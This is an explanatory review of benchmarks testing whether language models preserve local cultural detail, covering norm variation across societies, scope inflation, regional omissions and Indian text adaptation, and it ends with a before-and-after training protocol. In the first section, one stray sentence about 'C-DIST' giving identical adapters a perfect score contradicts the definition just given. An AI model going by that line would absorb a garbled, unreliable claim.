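A test of whether a model has kept local detail should be one the model fails if it treats different places alike. Some existing tests compare a model's estimates for many societies, some check how widely it applies a custom, and others record which places it leaves out.

### Spread between societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) uses a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party or bargaining in a restaurant, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). Each scenario combined one of 15 behaviours with one of ten situations. The researchers then asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating.

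They compared the estimates with the survey in two ways. The *compression ratio* for a scenario is

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies}}{\text{standard deviation of the survey averages across societies}}.$$

One measure is 1 if the model's ratings differ across societies as much as the survey's do, and 0 if the model gives every society the same rating. But C-DIST gives identical adapters a perfect score. The other measure is the correlation across societies, which shows whether the model gives higher ratings to the societies that are in fact more accepting.

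A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, as in this invented example:

| | Society A | Society B | Society C | Compression ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1 | 0 | 1 | | |
| Model 1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 has the right order but makes the differences too small. Model 2 has differences of the right size between the wrong societies.

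The four real models did poorly on both measures. Averaged over the 150 scenarios, their compression ratios were between 0.43 and 0.49 and their correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. Correcting for sampling noise raised these ranges only slightly, to 0.47–0.54 and 0.26–0.40.

The low correlations are the more worrying result. A forecaster who is unsure how societies differ should keep the estimates close to the overall average. If the forecaster's information has a correlation of $r$ with the truth, squared error is smallest when the spread of the estimates is $r$ times the true spread. By that standard, a model with a correlation of 0.3 should have a compression ratio of about 0.3. All four models had higher ratios than that, so their estimates varied more than their accuracy justified. Exaggerating the differences would raise the ratios without improving the correlations.

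The models were much better at estimating what people accept in general. Within a single society, their estimates for the 150 scenarios had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey. The average was lowest in Africa, but still between 0.76 and 0.79. All four models would therefore have looked competent on a test that covered only whether each behaviour was acceptable in each country.

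The four models also captured differences between societies better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing but 0.07 for talking. Across the models, correlations were higher for behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about how societies differ on these behaviours, but call this explanation provisional because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If they are right, keyword filters that favour explicit discussion of culture would make the imbalance worse.

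### Asking in the local language

The main experiment used English prompts, which might have hidden some of the local detail the models can produce. Eriksson and colleagues therefore repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the languages of the original survey. Correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and between 22% and 69% of the missing spread returned, depending on the model. Every model still understated the differences between societies.

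More spread did not always mean more accuracy. In another experiment, the researchers asked four models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages. Two models matched the surveyed differences more closely when asked in a society's own language than in English, but the other two did not.

Algeria and Saudi Arabia were a particularly clean comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The researchers measured how much of the surveyed difference between the two countries appeared in each model's estimates, with 1 meaning all of it and 0 meaning none. No model recovered the difference in either language, with results between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic.

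The survey is an imperfect standard because its samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70% of respondents were students. The sampling probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its match with the students' answers. The test also treats each society as a single average. A builder could apply the same formulas to regions within a country, but would first need a survey with enough respondents in each.

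### Where a custom applies

A model may know a custom and still apply it to people outside the group that follows it, an error called *scope inflation*. To measure this, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPEBENCH*, tested 21 models on 2,348 culture-specific norms from 49 countries and 975 norms they classed as universal, such as the ban on torture. In-country researchers supplied some of the culture-specific norms, and the rest came from existing collections.

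In one format, each model read a norm and labelled it universal or culture-specific. Scope inflation, the share of culture-specific norms that a model labelled universal, was 8% or lower for every model.

In another format, the model answered a separate yes-or-no question about each of four countries. One was the country the norm came from, another was from the same part of the world, and two were from elsewhere. Here the formula was

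$$\text{scope inflation} = \frac{\text{norms for which the model accepted at least one wrong country}}{\text{all culture-specific norms}}.$$

Suppose a model is asked about ten norms, with three wrong countries for each. It accepts one wrong country for each of two norms and all three for another. Scope inflation is 30% because three of the ten norms have at least one mistake, although only five of the 30 answers about wrong countries were mistaken.

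The highest rate in this format was 33%, and 18 of the 21 models had a higher rate than in the labelling format. The table shows five of them, along with how often they failed to recognise the country the norm came from:

| Model | Inflation when labelling | Inflation when asked country by country | Source country missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3.1% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.9% | 29.4% | 36.7% |
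| GPT-5.4 | 4.2% | 10.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.5% | 7.0% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.6% | 3.0% | 77.6% |

The two formats test for different mistakes. A model can correctly label a Chinese table rule as specific to some culture and still accept it as Japanese. The country-by-country format also gives the model three chances to go wrong on each norm. Those extra chances are only part of the explanation, because Llama 4 Maverick accepted the one country from the same region for 24.7% of norms.

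A low inflation rate can simply mean that a model usually answers "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest inflation rate in this format but rejected the true source country more than three quarters of the time. Builders should therefore report both figures. Two people who answered a sample of the same questions had an inflation rate of 8%.

Some of the measured inflation probably reflects correct knowledge. One norm in the benchmark, attributed to China, is that people must not stick chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice. People in Japan avoid this too, but the scoring rule would count a model's accepting the norm for Japan as an error. A benchmark with one source country per norm cannot distinguish between spreading a custom too widely and knowing that neighbouring countries share it.

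Liang and colleagues also tested how models respond to false claims. GPT-5.5 wrote the claims, which presented a local norm as universal or attributed it to a nearby country, and judged the models' replies. Replies endorsed the false universal claims or added new errors at most 17% of the time, compared with 41% to 71% for norms attributed to the wrong country. These results depend on GPT-5.5, though its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human checkers. The 8% and 33% figures come directly from the models' labels and yes-or-no answers, so they do not depend on GPT-5.5.

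To test for local detail, a builder could replace the four countries with four regions of one country. Residents of every region would need to check each custom, so that a shared custom counts as correct wherever people follow it.

### Places that never come up

Questions that name a place cannot show whether a model would ever mention it unprompted. Qadri tested this kind of omission with requests such as "I like art. Which city should I visit?" There were seven interests, and the model gave 280 replies in total. For each region of the world, the measure was

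$$p(\text{region}) = \frac{\text{replies that mention a city in the region}}{\text{all replies}}.$$

If 14 of the 280 replies mention a South American city, for example, the score for South America is 0.05. Since one reply can mention several cities, the scores can add up to more than 1.

| Region | Share of replies | Different cities | Most common city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern Europe | 48.9% | 10 | Rome (39%) |
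| Western Europe | 41.1% | 4 | Paris (94%) |
| Northern Europe | 27.9% | 1 | London (100%) |
| Northern Africa | 2.9% | 5 | Marrakech (60%) |
| Western, Central and Eastern Africa | 0% | 0 | none |

A builder who looked only at each region's share of replies, without counting the cities in them, would wrongly conclude that the model covered Northern Europe well. That region came up in about 78 replies, but all of them referred to London. Northern Africa came up in only about eight, but those included five cities.

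To study simplification, Qadri collected 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and had raters mark the themes in each description. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions mentioned culture least often were in Africa or Asia. Descriptions of African cities were more likely to discuss the economy than descriptions of cities elsewhere. The raters all worked in India, and Qadri acknowledges that they may not have known every place well enough to judge.

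The findings are dated because the study tested PaLM and PaLM 2, Google models that have long since been replaced. The method is still useful because it takes little effort and works at any scale. A developer could ask a model for a festival to see in Vietnam, before and after training, and count the provinces that come up. Some concentration on famous places is reasonable when the request is vague, but a province that appeared before training and no longer does would be a warning sign.

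### Changing the names and nothing else

In *DIWALI*, Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar (2025) looked for similar gaps within India. They listed 8,817 dishes, dances, garments, festivals and other items from all 36 states and union territories. GPT-4o helped find the items, and one of the researchers checked each by hand. The team then asked seven small open models to adapt American texts, mainly school maths problems, for Indian readers.

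Their *adaptation score* is the share of a model's replacements that appear in the list:

$$\text{adaptation score} = \frac{\text{replacements found in the list}}{\text{all replacements}}.$$

In the paper's example, a model changes muffins to paratha, Christmas to Diwali, and beer to ginseng. Paratha and Diwali are in the list but ginseng isn't, so the score is 2/3.

The researchers also mapped each replacement to a state. The foods that Gemma 2 2B chose came mainly from Uttar Pradesh, Madhya Pradesh, Maharashtra and Punjab, and none came from the northeastern states. The list of 1,419 foods includes 282 from the eight northeastern states and 172 from the other four, so a gap in the list cannot explain this. But the northeastern states have only about 4% of India's people, and a maths problem about muffins gives no reason to choose a dish from Nagaland. A fairer test would name the state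 and check whether the model could suggest a suitable replacement.

Shallow substitution can also earn a high adaptation score. In one original problem, Billy sells DVDs on Tuesday. Llama 3.1 8B changed this to Rohan selling CDs on Diwali. The name and the day are Indian, but selling CDs has nothing to do with the festival. In another problem, two children compete to eat fruit roll-ups, a sweet that comes in a roll. The model replaced these with jam-filled parathas, a kind of flatbread, which the children still "unroll".

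Five people from different parts of India rated 50 adaptations by each model for cultural relevance, from 0 to 5. The best model, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged only 2.68. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest average, 0.75, although on the maths problems it had the highest share of replacements that matched the list exactly, at 93%. Two language models acting as judges gave Llama 3.2 1B average scores of 2.7 and 3.2. These automatic scores are a poor substitute for local readers because they were so high for the worst adaptations.

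The seven models have one to nine billion parameters, so larger ones may do much better. Sahoo and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis of shallow adaptation rests on only a few examples.

### What a released model cannot show

All these tests examined already released models, so they can show that a model's answers lack local detail, but not that a larger instruction set removed it. The detail may never have been in the pretraining data, or general post-training may have suppressed it. The model may also have kept the detail but not used it in reply to that prompt. Eriksson and colleagues say they cannot tell from their own results whether the model lacks the knowledge or the prompt failed to elicit it.

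Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) did this with survey answers, dividing the spread of a model's answers by the spread of people's. The ratio was 1.22 for the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B, meaning its answers varied slightly more than people's. Instruction tuning with Tulu, a general-purpose open training recipe, lowered the ratio to about 0.59 and raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. Preference training then raised the ratio by 0.05. Part of the drop may come from a change in format, because the pretrained model completed a text, while the tuned models answered a request.

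When models in the same study were trained further on survey data, their accuracy rose by 8.2 to 14.6 points, but the spread ratio fell by another 0.05 to 0.14. A simple example helps explain how both can happen. If 60% of a group answer "yes" and 40% "no", a model that always answers "yes" matches a randomly chosen member's answer 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the group does matches only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Optimising accuracy on individual answers therefore rewards the model for dropping the minority view.

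*Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Cultural fine-tuning brought models' answers closer to those of the target groups but made the answers substantially less diverse. The trade-off appeared consistently when the researchers followed one model through training, but not when they compared different models. Builders who want to detect such a loss should therefore compare their model with earlier versions of itself rather than with other models.

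Regional knowledge can survive instruction tuning. For *CARTE*, Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,132 multiple-choice questions about the 13 regions of metropolitan France. They found that Gaperon 8B, a French-English model, averaged 64.5% before instruction tuning and 64.6% after. The questions come from published documents and cover subjects such as transport, industry and heritage, so they test recorded facts more than family customs.

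The largest models also do well on this test. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95%, compared with 76% for the best of the 32 smaller open models. An earlier Gemini model generated the questions, which may have raised Flash's score. Still, the result suggests that well-documented regional facts about a rich country are no longer hard for leading models.

These comparisons show that training can reduce variety while leaving factual knowledge in place. None of them tested a small multicultural instruction set against a large one, so they cannot show the effect of scaling up the data.

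### A before-and-after protocol

A builder can answer that question for a new dataset by training several versions of one base model. Each version should receive the same number of examples in total, with general examples making up the difference:

| Version | Cultural examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|
| Base | none | none |
| General | none | 500,000 |
| Small cultural set | 40,000 | 460,000 |
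| Full cultural set | 400,000 | 100,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. Comparing the base and general versions shows the effect of ordinary instruction tuning. Comparing the two cultural versions shows the effect of a larger cultural set, if the smaller set is a random sample of the larger. Because the full version has fewer general examples, the builder should also check general abilities. If local detail disappears, the builder could train another version with the deleted regional variants restored to see whether deduplication was the cause.

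Every version of the model should be tested on the same questions, with a few solved examples in the prompt to show the base model the format. In Almeida Carneiro and colleagues' tests of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the base version answered about 44% of the questions correctly without examples, and the instruction-tuned version about 57%. With three solved examples, both scored about 58%, so the apparent 13-point gain came almost entirely from practice with multiple-choice questions. An artificially low base score could easily hide a real loss of knowledge.

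The test questions should have answers that differ within a country, and the builder should report the results for each region. For each region, it helps to count the questions that the model answered correctly before training but incorrectly afterwards ($b$), and those it answered incorrectly before but correctly afterwards ($c$). The net change in correct answers is $c - b$, with a margin of error of roughly $2\sqrt{b+c}$.

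Suppose the test has 200 questions about southern Vietnam, and training makes 30 correct answers wrong and ten wrong answers correct. The net loss is 20 correct answers, with a margin of error of about 13, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the model also gained 12 correct answers on 200 questions about the north, the combined loss would be eight out of 400, and the national average would fall by only two percentage points.

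The builder should also measure how many minority answers the model can still produce. This requires the individual answers of people in each region, including those that an agreement rule would discard. INDICA's researchers collected such answers for India, though five people per region are too few for this purpose. With 20 people per region, the builder could define a minority answer as one that at least two people gave but that was not the most common. The measure is then

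$$\text{minority recovery} = \frac{\text{minority answers that the model produces}}{\text{all minority answers that residents gave}}.$$

For example, 12 of 20 residents might name one festival dish, 5 a second and 3 a third. The second and third dishes are the minority answers. If the model gives one of them before training and neither afterwards, its recovery for that question falls from 1/2 to 0. The builder should ask each version the question the same number of times, since more attempts produce more answers. Counting answers that no resident gave also helps, because a model could recover every minority dish by listing all the dishes in the country.

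A result should count as loss if the full version does worse than the version with the small cultural set in any of these ways:

- Accuracy for a region falls by more than the margin of error, even if the national score rises.
- Minority recovery falls by more than it does when the builder repeats the training with a different random seed.
- Estimates for different regions move closer together, and their correlation with residents' answers does not improve.

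A model that improves less on one region than on another has made unequal progress, but that isn't a loss. A smaller spread across regions isn't a loss by itself either, because a model that had exaggerated regional differences should reduce them.

When a loss appears, the builder should repeat the failed questions with the region named and a few solved examples in the prompt. If the model then answers correctly, it still has the information but no longer uses it without these cues, and adding training examples that mention regional differences may be enough to fix this. If it still fails, the builder will probably need to restore the missing local material and retrain the model.
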